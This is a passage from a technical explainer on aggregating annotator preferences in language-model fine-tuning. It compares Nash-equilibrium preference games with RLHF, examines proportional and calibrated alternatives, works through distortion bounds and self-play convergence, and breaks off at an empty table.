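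If 51% of annotators prefer A to the only alternative, B, the equilibrium policy gives A every time, just as it would if 99% did. How much the equilibrium helps minorities therefore depends on how often prompts lack a Condorcet winner, which nobody yet knows for human annotators.

### Two responses with a KL penalty

In practice developers keep the KL penalty, which softens the outcome. Suppose a share 1/2 + m of annotators prefers A to B, and the reference policy gives both equally often. Under the penalty, a player's best reply to a fixed opponent has the same closed form as the RLHF optimum, with the win rate in place of the reward. The equilibrium policy π* is its own best reply, so

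π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*) / τ).

If π* gives A with probability p, then A beats π* with probability 1/2 + m(1 − p), and B beats it with probability 1/2 − mp. The difference is m whatever p is, and therefore

log(π*(A) / π*(B)) = m / τ.

In RLHF, the reward gap equals the log-odds of the preference. With β as the weight of its penalty, the tuned policy satisfies

log(π(A) / π(B)) = log((1/2 + m) / (1/2 − m)) / β.

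For small m, the right side is about 4m/β. A 51–49 split has m = 0.01, so the log-odds are 0.01/τ for the equilibrium and 0.04/β for RLHF. RLHF with a penalty four times as large (β = 4τ) gives practically the same policy as the equilibrium.

| τ | Share of A at the equilibrium | Share of A under RLHF, β = τ | Share of A under RLHF, β = 4τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 51.0% | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 59.9% | 52.5% |
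| 0.01 | 73.1% | 98.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The two methods give somewhat different probabilities when the majority is large. With τ = 0.1 and β = 0.4, a 75–25 split gives A a probability of 92.4% at the equilibrium and 94.0% under RLHF. In a 99–1 split, B has a probability of 0.7% at the equilibrium but only 0.001% under RLHF, because a win rate cannot exceed one while a reward gap has no upper limit. With two responses, both methods favour the same one and behave almost alike. The choice between them matters much more with three or more responses, because the methods can then favour different responses, or only one of them may mix several.

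The penalty does keep some probability on the minority's preferred response, but how much depends on τ and the reference policy as well as on the size of the minority. In the table, the same 49% of annotators get their preferred response anywhere from almost half the time to almost never. If the reference policy gives B nine times as often as A, the equilibrium at τ = 0.01 gives B 77% of the time, although most annotators prefer A. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object to relying on the penalty in RLHF because it moves the policy back towards a pretrained model that nobody has shown to be aligned. The objection applies equally to the penalised game.

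### Mixing is not proportional

Even when the equilibrium mixes responses, a larger group can fare worse than a smaller one. In the three-group example, the second-largest group's favourite response appears least often. The last two rows of the table show what happens if 5% of all annotators move from group 1, which ranks the responses A, B, C, to group 2, which ranks them B, C, A.

| | A | B | C |
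|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators who rank it first | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Annotators who rank it first, after the move | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Equilibrium after the move | 50% | 30% | 20% |

A's probability stays at 50% even though it loses an eighth of its first-choice supporters, while C's probability falls by a third even though it keeps all of its supporters.

A response can lose probability because annotators rank it higher. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this failure of monotonicity among the equilibrium's weaknesses. Suppose 40% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, 20% rank them C, A, B and 10% rank them C, B, A. The equilibrium gives A 50%, B 25% and C 25%. If the last 10% now move A above B, A's margin over B doubles, and the equilibrium gives A 40%, B 20% and C 40%. The extra support for A weakens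 B, the only response that beats C, so C gains probability.

An equilibrium mixture can also leave out a large group's favorite response. Suppose 49% of annotators like a fourth response, D, best, while the other 51% rank it last, and both camps divide evenly among the three cyclic rankings of A, B and C. Each of A, B and C then beats D by 51% to 49%. The equilibrium gives A, B and C a probability of one third each and D a probability of zero, although D has almost three times as many first-choice supporters as any other response. Voting theorists call A, B and C the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside it. If no two responses tie, the equilibrium never includes a response from outside this set.

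### Changing the payoff does not help

A developer could apply a function Ψ to the preference probabilities instead of using the plain win rate as the payoff. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that the equilibrium always gives the Condorcet winner, where one exists, exactly when Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for every t above one half and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below it. Nearly any payoff that rewards winning a majority meets this condition, so rescaling the preferences this way still leaves a 49% minority with nothing.

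They then ask whether a less conventional payoff could reproduce the population's preferences. They aim for the preference-matching policy, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024 for preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model. This policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). The odds between two responses equal the odds that an annotator prefers one to the other, so a 51–49 preference produces a 51–49 policy. RLHF produces this policy when the reference policy is uniform and β = 1, as the first row of the penalty table shows. Xiao and colleagues slightly modified the RLHF objective to produce it by design.

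For the game, Shi and colleagues prove that this is impossible under three conditions:

- When both players give the same response, the payoff is a constant C that depends neither on the target policy nor on the number of possible responses, n.
- When they give different responses i and j, the payoff is f(π_i / π_j), where π is the target policy and f is a smooth function that does not depend on n.
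- The target policy is the only equilibrium policy, whatever the target is, provided that it gives every response some probability.

The second condition reflects the information available from comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the preference between two responses depends only on the ratio of their target probabilities, so any smooth Ψ gives a payoff of this form.

If the target policy is the unique equilibrium, every reply by the opponent must have the same payoff against it. The only smooth functions that make this true for every target have the form f(u) = c + d/u, with C = c − (n − 1)d. Because C, c and d cannot depend on n, d must be zero. The payoff is then the same constant everywhere, so every policy is an equilibrium and the target is not the only one.

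Shi and colleagues point out that a solution exists if the payoff may depend on n. The first player receives n − 1 when the responses match and −π_j / π_i otherwise. In the 51–49 case, the payoff is 1 for a match, −0.96 for giving A against B and −1.04 for giving B against A. The first player does well by guessing the opponent's response, so the payoff no longer measures which response annotators prefer. For a language model, n is also enormous and unknown.

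The theorem does not cover games with a KL penalty. If the payoff is the log-odds of the preference and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the penalised game has the same solution as RLHF. That solution matches preferences exactly when the reference policy is uniform and τ = 1. A harder problem is that preference matching has no agreed definition for populations that do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, which are the ones that motivate the game.

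### A rule that aims at proportion

Kim and colleagues propose an axiom, population-proportional alignment, that requires each response's probability to be at least some fixed positive multiple of the share of annotators who rank it first. A multiple of one means exact proportion. Neither the equilibrium nor RLHF without a penalty satisfies the axiom for any positive multiple, since both can assign zero probability to a response with 49% support. No rule can satisfy the axiom and also always choose the Condorcet winner.

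Drawing an annotator at random and giving that person's favourite response would produce each response in exact proportion to the number of annotators who like it best. But those numbers cannot always be worked out from pairwise comparisons. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and nobody likes B best. If all six possible rankings are equally common, every pair still splits evenly, but B is the favourite of a third of the annotators.

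Comparisons do set an upper limit on each response's first-choice share. Everyone whose favourite is y prefers y to any alternative, so their share cannot exceed y's lowest win rate,

u(y) = min_{y′ ≠ y} P(y ≻ y′).

Kim and colleagues give each response a probability proportional to this limit. In the three-group example, the lowest win rates are 40% for A, 35% for B and 25% for C. These sum to 100%, so the policy reproduces the groups' shares exactly. With only two responses, the policy also gives 51% and 49%. In general, every response gets at least 1/Σu of its first-choice share, and the developer can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons.

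The guarantee can be weak when there are many responses. Kim and colleagues prove that no method restricted to pairwise preferences can guarantee every response more than 2/M of its first-choice share in every population, where M is the number of responses, or 2% of that share with 100 responses. Duplicates also cause a problem. If the three-group example contains A in two wordings and annotators split evenly between them, both wordings have a lowest win rate of 40%. The rule then gives the two wordings 57% in total, B 25% and C 18%, while the equilibrium would keep the original 50–20–30 division.

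Proportional policies also win fewer comparisons. Kim and colleagues sampled comparisons from 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and measured how often each policy's choice beat a film picked at random.

| Method | Win rate against a random film | Worst-served film's probability relative to its first-choice share |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0% |
| Equilibrium | 77.1% | 0% |
| Proportional rule | 59.9% | 49% |

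An adjustable version of the rule shifts probability towards responses whose lowest win rate is higher. At its extreme, it always gives the response whose lowest win rate is highest, as the leader does in Stackelberg learning. Tests with a 3-billion-parameter language model compared the proportional rule only with DPO. On synthetic questions about favourite colours, the proportional rule won 61.6% of comparisons with the original model and DPO won 85.7%, but DPO gave at least one colour almost none of its share. The differences were much smaller on general instructions, where GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences.

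### Several reward functions instead of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) keeps reward functions but trains a small set of them, each with a weight, instead of just one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward functions that favour one response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. In the three-group example, the set is perfectly calibrated if it has one reward function for each group's ranking, with weights of 40%, 35% and 25%.

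Each reward function produces its own tuned policy. The developer can show users all the policies' responses, merge the responses into one answer, let users choose a policy, or sample a policy according to its weight. The method does not require annotators' group labels, but it does require several annotators per pair, because its targets are the observed shares of annotators preferring each response, not majority verdicts.

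Halpern and colleagues prove that an average squared error of ε requires only on the order of 1/ε reward functions, however many annotators there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they train the functions one at a time, each on the error left by the previous ones. On four datasets, two to four reward functions were enough to beat the best possible result for a single function that always picks one response in each pair. This is a fairly weak baseline, because such a function has a squared error of at least 0.16 on a 60–40 pair, while Bradley-Terry scores that predict 60% would have none. The experiments also used the reward functions to rank sampled responses, without training a separate policy on each.

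Calibration on pairs does not ensure that first choices are represented. In the population where all six rankings are equally common, two reward functions that rank the responses A, B, C and C, B, A are together perfectly calibrated. A model that samples from the two policies would never give B, the favourite of a third of annotators. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data cannot solve this and suggest asking annotators to rank more than two responses or pick the best of several.

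### Offering users several responses

The conflict eases if the model can give k responses and let the user pick one. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) measure the share of users who find at least one of the k responses as good as a rival's single response. They prove that some policy, sampled k times independently, achieves a share of at least k/(k + 1) against every rival, and that no method can guarantee more in general. Two responses guarantee 67%, four guarantee 80% and nine guarantee 90%. The guarantee approaches 100% as k grows, which is why the title calls the alignment "universal".

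Sampling repeatedly from the ordinary equilibrium can fail to produce any of this improvement. In the 51–49 case, all ten draws are A, which still loses to B among 49% of users. With only two draws, a policy that chooses A or B with equal probability produces both responses half the time and succeeds with at least 87% of users, whichever response the rival gives.

Cai and Zheng find suitable policies through a game with k + 1 players. Each player gives one response and wins if a user prefers it to all the others. A player's payoff is its probability of winning. Suppose all players use the same policy and none can gain by changing. By symmetry, each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. A rival that replaces one player cannot win more often than that, so the other k players' responses together satisfy the user at least k/(k + 1) of the time.

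The 87% figure counts a user as satisfied when one of the k responses is identical to the rival's, whereas the ordinary preference game counts identical responses as half a win. The difference has a large effect. If identical responses counted as a full success in the 51–49 case, the best policy for a single draw would give A 51% of the time and B 49%, and it would succeed 75% of the time against either response.

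A policy that achieves the k-response guarantee must include every response that more than 1/(k + 1) of users like best. This protects large minorities but weakens the guarantee for a user who sees only one response. A policy designed for four responses guarantees only 20% when the user sees one, compared with 50% for the ordinary equilibrium. Cai and Zheng report no experiments testing the theory on language models.

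### The case for majority rule

Maura-Rivero and colleagues defend the equilibrium on different grounds. They want a model to follow the majority where there is a clear winner and to randomise only where majorities contradict one another. On this view, the lottery is meant to resolve deadlocks and need not represent groups in proportion to their size, so neither the 51–49 case nor the 50–20–30 mixture is an objection to the equilibrium.

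If each user gets one response and the model has no information about which group they belong to, majority rule also satisfies more people than proportional sampling. In an 80–20 split, majority rule gives 80% of users the response they prefer. Proportional sampling gives each user the majority's response 80% of the time, so on average only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% get the one they prefer. Minority users get their preferred response 20% of the time instead of never, but majority users get theirs only 80% of the time. Methods that use information about a user's group can avoid this trade-off.

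Proportional sampling also reproduces mistakes. If 20% of annotators prefer an answer that wrongly names Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president, a proportional model will give that answer 20% of the time. Halpern and colleagues themselves say calibration may be unsuitable for highly contested or sensitive questions, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

Majority rule can also favour compromise. Suppose 49% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another 49% rank them C, B, A, and 2% like B best. B beats both A and C by 51% to 49%, so the equilibrium always gives B, which nobody ranks last. A language model can often write such a compromise, so comparing only two opposed answers may overstate the conflict.

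The defence holds only if the annotators' majority is also a majority of the users, and a minority on one question has a fair chance of being in the majority on others. If people split 51–49 on every contested prompt and the splits are independent, each person gets the response they prefer about 51% of the time, but if the same 49% are outvoted every time, they never do.

Those who prefer proportional outcomes must assume that the disagreement reflects values rather than errors, and that a lottery represents people even when they receive the other side's answer. They also need a way to decide when two wordings count as the same response. Offering several responses avoids much of this dispute, but one must still be chosen. Cai and Zheng note that users may not want to read a long list and that an automatic selector can choose wrongly.

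## Average satisfaction under the two approaches

A comparison counts a slight preference as much as a strong one, so a policy that no other policy beats could still leave people much less satisfied on average than another policy. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) works out how large this loss can be. Under their assumptions, the equilibrium has the best worst-case guarantee that any method can offer from one comparison per user, while RLHF has a weaker guarantee and, in some settings, none.

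### Order and strength of preference

Suppose a utility between 0 and 1 measures how much a person values a response. To 60% of users, response A is worth 0.2 and response B is worth 0.1. To the other 40%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. The average utility is 0.12 for A and 0.46 for B. If all users always pick the response they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons, and both the equilibrium and RLHF without a penalty give A every time. Always giving B would produce the highest possible average, about 3.8 times what users get from A.

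A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take in any population. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the measure for voting rules in 2006. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best average, while one with a distortion of 4 may achieve only a quarter of it. If people always choose the option they value more, the distortion of majority rule has no upper limit. For example, if A were worth only 0.01 to the 60% and B were worth nothing to them, every comparison would come out as before, but the ratio would be 67.

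The same problem arises between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The two preferences look alike in comparison data, although the second matters far more.

Inconsistent choices give some information about how strong a preference is, because people waver more between responses they value about equally. Suppose each user in the first example picks A with probability σ(5 × (utility of A − utility of B)), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The 60% who slightly prefer A pick it 62% of the time, while the other 40% pick B more than 99% of the time. A wins 38% of all comparisons, so both methods switch to B, the better response on average. If the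 multiplier were above about 16 instead of 5, the 60% would pick A consistently enough for it to win again.

Comparisons give incomplete information about the size of a utility gap because the logistic curve flattens out, so doubling a large gap barely changes the choice probabilities. Halpern and colleagues note that comparisons can reliably identify the response with the highest average utility only if choice probabilities rise linearly with the gap.

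### The bounds

Gölz and colleagues assume that each user has a private utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(β · (u(y) − u(y′))). The parameter β is the same for everyone and measures how strongly choices depend on differences in utility. Utilities can differ between users in any way, so the pooled preferences may not fit a single Bradley-Terry model and can form cycles.

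With unlimited data, the distortion of the equilibrium is exactly

(β/2) · (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. No method that sees one comparison per user can guarantee less when there are many possible responses. RLHF without a KL penalty picks the response with the highest Borda score, and its distortion lies between the limits in the table. DPO has the same optimum and therefore the same distortion.

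| β | Chance of preferring a response worth 1 to one worth 0 | Distortion of the equilibrium | Distortion of RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.5 to 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.0 to 25.0 |

For large β, RLHF's distortion is between about β, which is twice the equilibrium's distortion, and about β²/4. Nobody has determined where in that range it falls. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a plausible value is β ≈ 4.6, at which people choose the worst response over the best in 1% of comparisons between the two. The equilibrium's distortion is then 2.34, so the equilibrium achieves at least 43% of the best possible average satisfaction.

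None of these limits depends on the number of possible responses. In the classical theory, where choices always follow utilities, the distortion of even the best randomised voting rule grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options, and the distortion of the Borda rule has no finite limit. A bound that grows with the number of options would be useless for a language model, which has an enormous number of possible responses.

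### The proof for the equilibrium

Write U(y) for the average utility of response y, and U(π) for the average utility of the responses that policy π gives. The proof relies on one inequality, which limits how far a win rate can exceed one half:

P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 ≤ β · (L · U(y) − ℓ · U(y′)).

Here L = 1/4 is the slope of the logistic curve at zero, and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2) / β is its average slope between 0 and β. ℓ is smaller than L because the curve flattens away from zero. For β = 5, ℓ is about 0.099.

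To derive the inequality, take one user who values y at u and y′ at v.

- If u ≥ v, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, so the user's probability of preferring y exceeds one half by at most βL(u − v). Since v is not negative, replacing L by the smaller ℓ in front of v can only raise this limit, to β(Lu − ℓv).
- If u < v, the curve lies below the straight line that joins its values at −β and 0, so the limit is βℓ(u − v). Replacing ℓ by the larger L in front of u again gives at most β(Lu − ℓv).

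Averaging over all users gives the inequality for responses, and averaging over the responses of two policies gives it for policies.

Now let π* be the equilibrium policy and π_w the policy with the highest average utility. The developer does not know π_w, but the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every rival, including this one. Therefore

0 ≤ P(π* ≻ π_w) − 1/2 ≤ β · (L · U(π*) − ℓ · U(π_w)),

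and so U(π_w) / U(π*) ≤ L/ℓ, which equals the factor above.

This argument does not work for RLHF because the Borda winner may lose to π_w. The Borda winner is only guaranteed to win at least half the time against a randomly drawn candidate. Gölz and colleagues have to use the inequality twice, once to compare the winner with the average candidate and once to compare it with the best response, so their upper limit for RLHF is the square of L/ℓ.

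The proof for the equilibrium also works if both players must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy, as long as π_w is within the same limit. It holds for every reference policy, every limit and every way of choosing pairs to compare, provided that each pair is sometimes chosen. If the developer uses a KL penalty instead, the equilibrium achieves the same fraction of the best average satisfaction among policies no further from the reference policy than the equilibrium is. This guarantee means little when the penalty is very large, because the tuned policy then stays close to the reference policy and is compared only with policies at least as close.

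### Why no method can guarantee more

Suppose β = 5 and there are a hundred responses. Of the users, 19.9% value one response, S, at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80.1% value S at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The smaller group picks S over another response 99.3% of the time and the larger group does so 37.8% of the time, so S wins half of its comparisons overall. The other responses also tie with one another. Since every pair splits evenly, no amount of data can identify S.

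Response S has an average utility of 0.199, and each of the other responses has 0.080. A method that can only guess picks S one time in a hundred, so its average utility is 0.081, and the ratio of S's average utility to this is 2.4. With more responses and a utility below 0.1 for the larger group, the ratio approaches the equilibrium's 2.53.

If each user makes several comparisons, a method could detect that the same few people keep choosing S. The equilibrium and RLHF do not use information about who made which comparison, so this does not help them. Other kinds of feedback could also help. Halpern and colleagues review work showing that asking for the best of three responses can reveal far more about a population under suitable conditions, and that the time people take to answer gives information about how strong their preference is. Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they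 would pay for the better response, which took them roughly 6–10% longer than choosing one.

### How a fitted reward can fail

A KL limit can make RLHF much worse, because the policy may then have to choose between responses whose rewards are inaccurate. The following case adapts a construction by Gölz and colleagues and uses β = 5.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to 97% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
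| Utility to 3% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |
| Share of candidates for comparison | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Win rate against C | 3.2% | 3.6% | 50% |

In direct comparisons, 71% prefer A to B. But almost all comparisons involving A or B are against C, and B does slightly better against C because of its few enthusiasts. B therefore has a higher Borda score and a higher reward than A.

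This would do no harm if the policy could produce C, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference policy splits almost evenly between A and B and assigns C so little probability that no permitted policy can produce it noticeably often. The RLHF policy then produces B almost every time, although A has 6.5 times B's average utility. The equilibrium policy produces A, because the game compares the permitted policies directly.

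The ratio grows exponentially with β. When β = 10 and A has a utility of 0.1 for the majority, a minority of 0.02% is enough to put B ahead, and the ratio is 500. A and B together must then make up less than about one in 10,500 candidates.

These cases depend on a large mismatch, since annotators compare mostly C, which the reference policy almost never produces. A developer who reuses comparisons of another model's responses could face a milder mismatch. It is still unknown whether RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially when the candidates come from the reference policy itself.

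Even without a KL limit, RLHF can fail if the developer does not draw the two responses in a pair independently. Gölz and colleagues construct a chain of responses for three groups of equal size. The first response is worth 1/3 to everyone. Each new response removes all the utility of the group that values the previous one most and adds slightly less than half of that amount to each of the other two groups. With β = 5, 51% prefer the second response to the first, but average utility falls from 0.333 to 0.325. It falls to 0.265 by the fourth response and approaches zero as the chain gets longer. If almost all comparisons are between neighbouring responses, the fitted reward rises at every step, so RLHF picks the last response and its distortion has no upper limit.

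Developers do not normally pair responses like this, but some pairing is selective. For example, Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, shows new and highly ranked models more often. It ranks the models with a Bradley-Terry fit, and Gölz and colleagues warn that such rankings may not reflect how useful the models are on average.

### How much depends on the assumptions

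A comparison depends only on the product of β and the gap in utility, so the data cannot separate the two. An annotator with strong preferences who answers carelessly can look the same as one with weak preferences who answers carefully. Assuming the same β for all annotators means treating the consistency of their answers as a measure of how much they care.

The proof still works if β varies from person to person, but the factor is larger. If β ranges from β₁ to β₂, the same steps give a factor of at most β₂ / (4 · (σ(β₁) − 1/2)). For a range of 3 to 6 this is 3.3, compared with 1.7 if everyone had β = 3 and 3.0 if everyone had β = 6.

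Averaging also assumes that a utility of 0.5 means the same for everyone. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) justifies averages with a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem shows that if a society's preferences obey the standard axioms for choice under risk, and the society is indifferent whenever all its members are, it must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine how to weight one person against another.

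Distortion is a ratio, so its size also depends partly on where we choose to set zero on the utility scale. If we halve every utility in the 60–40 example, add 0.5 to each and double β, all choice probabilities stay the same, but the ratio between the two averages falls from 3.8 to 1.3.

The same proof works if the logistic curve is replaced by any other symmetric curve that flattens as the gap grows, with that curve's slopes in place of L and ℓ. Whitfill and Slocum argue that the logistic form is wrong, because the amounts in their 25,000 willingness-to-pay judgements cluster more closely around the centre than they would under a logistic distribution. This is weak evidence, since their distribution pools many different pairs of responses, while the Bradley-Terry model describes repeated choices between the same two.

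The exact factor assumes the developer knows the preference function. If a preference model's estimates are off by at most δ, the equilibrium's guaranteed average falls by at most 4δ/β, which is 0.04 for δ = 0.05 and β = 5. The same reduction applies if training stops at a policy that some rival beats by up to δ. Gölz and colleagues also bound the error from limited data, but their bound becomes very loose when some responses rarely appear in comparisons. Most of a language model's possible responses never appear at all, so the guarantee depends on how well the preference model generalises to them.

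### Worst cases and typical data

The equilibrium has a better worst case than RLHF, but it can give a lower average utility in some populations. In the earlier colour example, three people rank the colours blue, red, green and two rank them red, green, blue. Suppose a first choice is worth 1, a second choice 0.5 and a third choice 0. With β = 5, blue still wins a majority against both other colours, so the equilibrium gives blue, with an average utility of 0.6. RLHF with equal sampling gives red, with an average of 0.7.

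The equilibrium comes much closer to the best average when people nearly agree. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), which extends the guarantee to several groups at once, proves that the equilibrium falls short of the best average by at most L/ℓ − 1 times a measure of disagreement. This measure is the average utility if everyone could have their own favourite, minus the best average that a single policy can achieve. If these two averages are 0.85 and 0.80 and β = 5, the equilibrium achieves at least 0.72, whereas the general factor guarantees only 0.32.

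Brodkey and colleagues also simulated comparisons from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, treating the ratings as utilities. The simulated choices always favored the higher-rated coffee, except in ties, so β was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee. For the worst-served of six overlapping groups, the best average utility was still only 1.28 times the equilibrium's. In a similar test using a language model's ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", the ratio was 1.36.

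Wojtowicz and colleagues studied a different rule, which picks a person at random and follows that person's wishes. Its distortion is unbounded, because a small group may care intensely about something while a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. They found no such pattern in choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, and the rule lost only a limited share of the best possible average satisfaction. But they estimated each person's utilities from that person's own comparisons, so they could not detect strong preferences that comparisons fail to reveal.

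Neither study compares the equilibrium with RLHF. Comparing them on real model responses would require ratings, or another measure of preference strength, from the same people who choose between the responses.

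## Self-play: one model playing both sides

The equilibrium of the three-group example takes a few lines of algebra. A language model has far too many possible responses for this method, so a developer has to approach the equilibrium through training. Game theorists have long known that two players can reach it by repeatedly adjusting to each other, provided each follows a suitable learning rule. Swamy and colleagues show that in the preference game, a single model can do this by playing against itself.

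### Learning without regret

Suppose two players repeat the preference game for T rounds. In round t the first player uses policy p_t and the second uses q_t, and each then learns how well every response would have done against the other's policy. The first player's regret is the number of extra wins it could have expected by giving the best single response in every round:

Reg(T) = max_y Σ_t P(y ≻ q_t) − Σ_t P(p_t ≻ q_t).

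In the three-group example, suppose the opponent gives A in 60 rounds and B in 40. Always giving A would win 56 rounds on average, always giving B 41 and always giving C 46. A player whose answers win 52 rounds on average has a regret of 4, or 0.04 per round.

A learning algorithm is no-regret if Reg(T)/T approaches zero as T grows, whatever the opponent does. Always giving the response with the best record so far does not achieve this. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) explains that small oscillations in the opponent's play can keep such a player switching at the wrong moments, and its regret can then grow in proportion to T. No-regret algorithms avoid this by spreading probability over several responses and shifting it gradually. The best of them keep regret to the order of √T.

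### Why two learners reach equilibrium on average

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire connected regret to equilibrium in the 1990s. Let V be the expected number of rounds the first player wins, and let p̄ and q̄ be the two players' average policies over all rounds.

- The best single response against the second player would have won V + Reg₁(T) rounds. The highest win rate that any rival can achieve against q̄ is therefore (V + Reg₁(T)) / T.
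- By the same reasoning, the highest win rate against p̄ is (T − V + Reg₂(T)) / T.

The two win rates add up to 1 + (Reg₁(T) + Reg₂(T)) / T. Each is at least one half, because a rival can always copy the policy and tie with it. So neither exceeds one half by more than (Reg₁(T) + Reg₂(T)) / T, which goes to zero if both players use no-regret algorithms.

*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) used this result to find the von Neumann winner by running two copies of a learning algorithm against each other, an approach known as sparring. With language models, sparring means keeping two large networks in memory and training each against the other. Swamy and colleagues point out that such adversarial training is known to be unstable.

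### One learner instead of two

The second player can be dropped because the game is symmetric. Suppose both players run the same algorithm from the same starting policy, and let p_t and q_t be their policies in round t. The payoff for response y is P(y ≻ q_t) for the first player and 1 − P(p_t ≻ y), which equals P(y ≻ p_t), for the second. If p_t and q_t are the same, every response has the same payoff for both players, so they make the same update and still have the same policy in round t + 1. By induction, their policies never differ. If the algorithm makes random choices, the argument still holds when the players share the random draws.

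The second player is therefore a copy of the first, and the developer can train one policy against itself. The argument depends on P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) adding up to one. A preference model biased towards the first response in its input breaks this condition, but averaging its probabilities over both orders restores it.

The guarantee is also simpler because the policy wins exactly half the time against itself. The best rival's win rate against the averaged policy is 1/2 + Reg(T)/T. Swamy and colleagues state the result as 2Reg(T)/T because they add up what both players could gain by deviating. They call the method Self-Play Preference Optimization, or SPO. The similarly named SPPO, from *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), is a separate method with its own loss function.

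The theorem assumes the learner sees every response's win rate in every round. Swamy and colleagues extend it to the case where each round produces only one comparison, between two responses sampled from the current policy. The algorithm divides each result by the probability of sampling that response, so rare responses count correctly on average, and it occasionally tries a response at random. The averaged policy still approaches the equilibrium, at a rate of roughly 1/√T. If people supply the labels, the developer can hold the policy fixed while collecting a batch of comparisons.

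### How fast the average converges

For a game with n possible responses, Swamy and colleagues obtain a bound of 8√(log n / T) on the two players' combined gains, measured in margins, after T updates. The bound depends on n only through its logarithm, but even the logarithm is large for a language model. With responses of 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and a vocabulary of 100,000, log n is about 11,500. It then takes about 74 million updates for the bound to guarantee that no rival wins more than 52.5% of the time. Training may well do better than this worst case, but the theorem cannot be used to predict how much better.

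The guarantee improves when one response beats every other by a margin of more than Δ and no margin between the others exceeds Δ. The combined gains then shrink roughly as n/(ΔT), so halving them takes twice as many rounds, instead of the four times as many required by the general bound. The faster rate depends on n instead of its logarithm, so it is useful mainly for small sets of options. Its conditions also imply that the same response is the best reply to every opponent. That response therefore has the highest Borda score however the developer samples candidates, and a flexible reward model would pick it too. The faster rate shows that self-play needs relatively few rounds in easy cases, but it doesn't cover the cases that motivate treating preference fine-tuning as a game.

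### The first step favours the Borda winner

The learning rule that Swamy and colleagues give for language models multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its win rate:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)).

This is the multiplicative weights update, also known as Hedge, and η is the step size. The formula has the same form as the RLHF optimum, with the win rate as the reward, the current policy as the reference policy and a KL penalty coefficient of 1/η. Each step of self-play is thus a small RLHF problem, and the reward changes each time.

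In the three-group example, if all three responses start out equally likely, A wins 51.7% of the time against this uniform policy, B 53.3% and C 45.0%. These are the Borda scores under equal sampling. With η = 2, the update multiplies the probabilities by e^1.033, e^1.067 and e^0.900, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives A 34.4%, B 35.5% and C 30.1%. The first step favours B, as the fitted reward does.

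The two methods diverge from the second step onwards. As Munos and colleagues point out, a reward model implicitly compares each response with those in its training data, so maximising the reward resembles playing against a fixed opponent. After 40 of the same updates against a uniform opponent, the policy gives B 79% of the time, A 21% and C 0.1%, and B's share keeps growing towards 100%. Under self-play, the opponent also starts giving B more often, which makes A a better reply because A beats B.

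The colour example shows that self-play can change the result even when preferences contain no cycle. Red has the highest Borda score because everyone prefers it to green, although a majority prefers blue to red. If the policy gives green with probability g, red's win rate exceeds blue's by 0.5g − 0.1, so red gains on blue only while green's share is above 20%. Green always has the lowest win rate, so self-play soon pushes its share below 20%, and blue then gains on red. The policy ends at blue, the Condorcet winner, whereas a fixed uniform opponent would have led it to red.

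### The policy circles while its average converges

In the three-group example, self-play never converges. The table continues from the first step. The average includes every policy before the current one, starting with the initial uniform policy.

| Updates | Current policy (A, B, C) | Best rival's win rate against it | Average of earlier policies (A, B, C) | Best rival's win rate against the average |
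|---|---|---|---|---|
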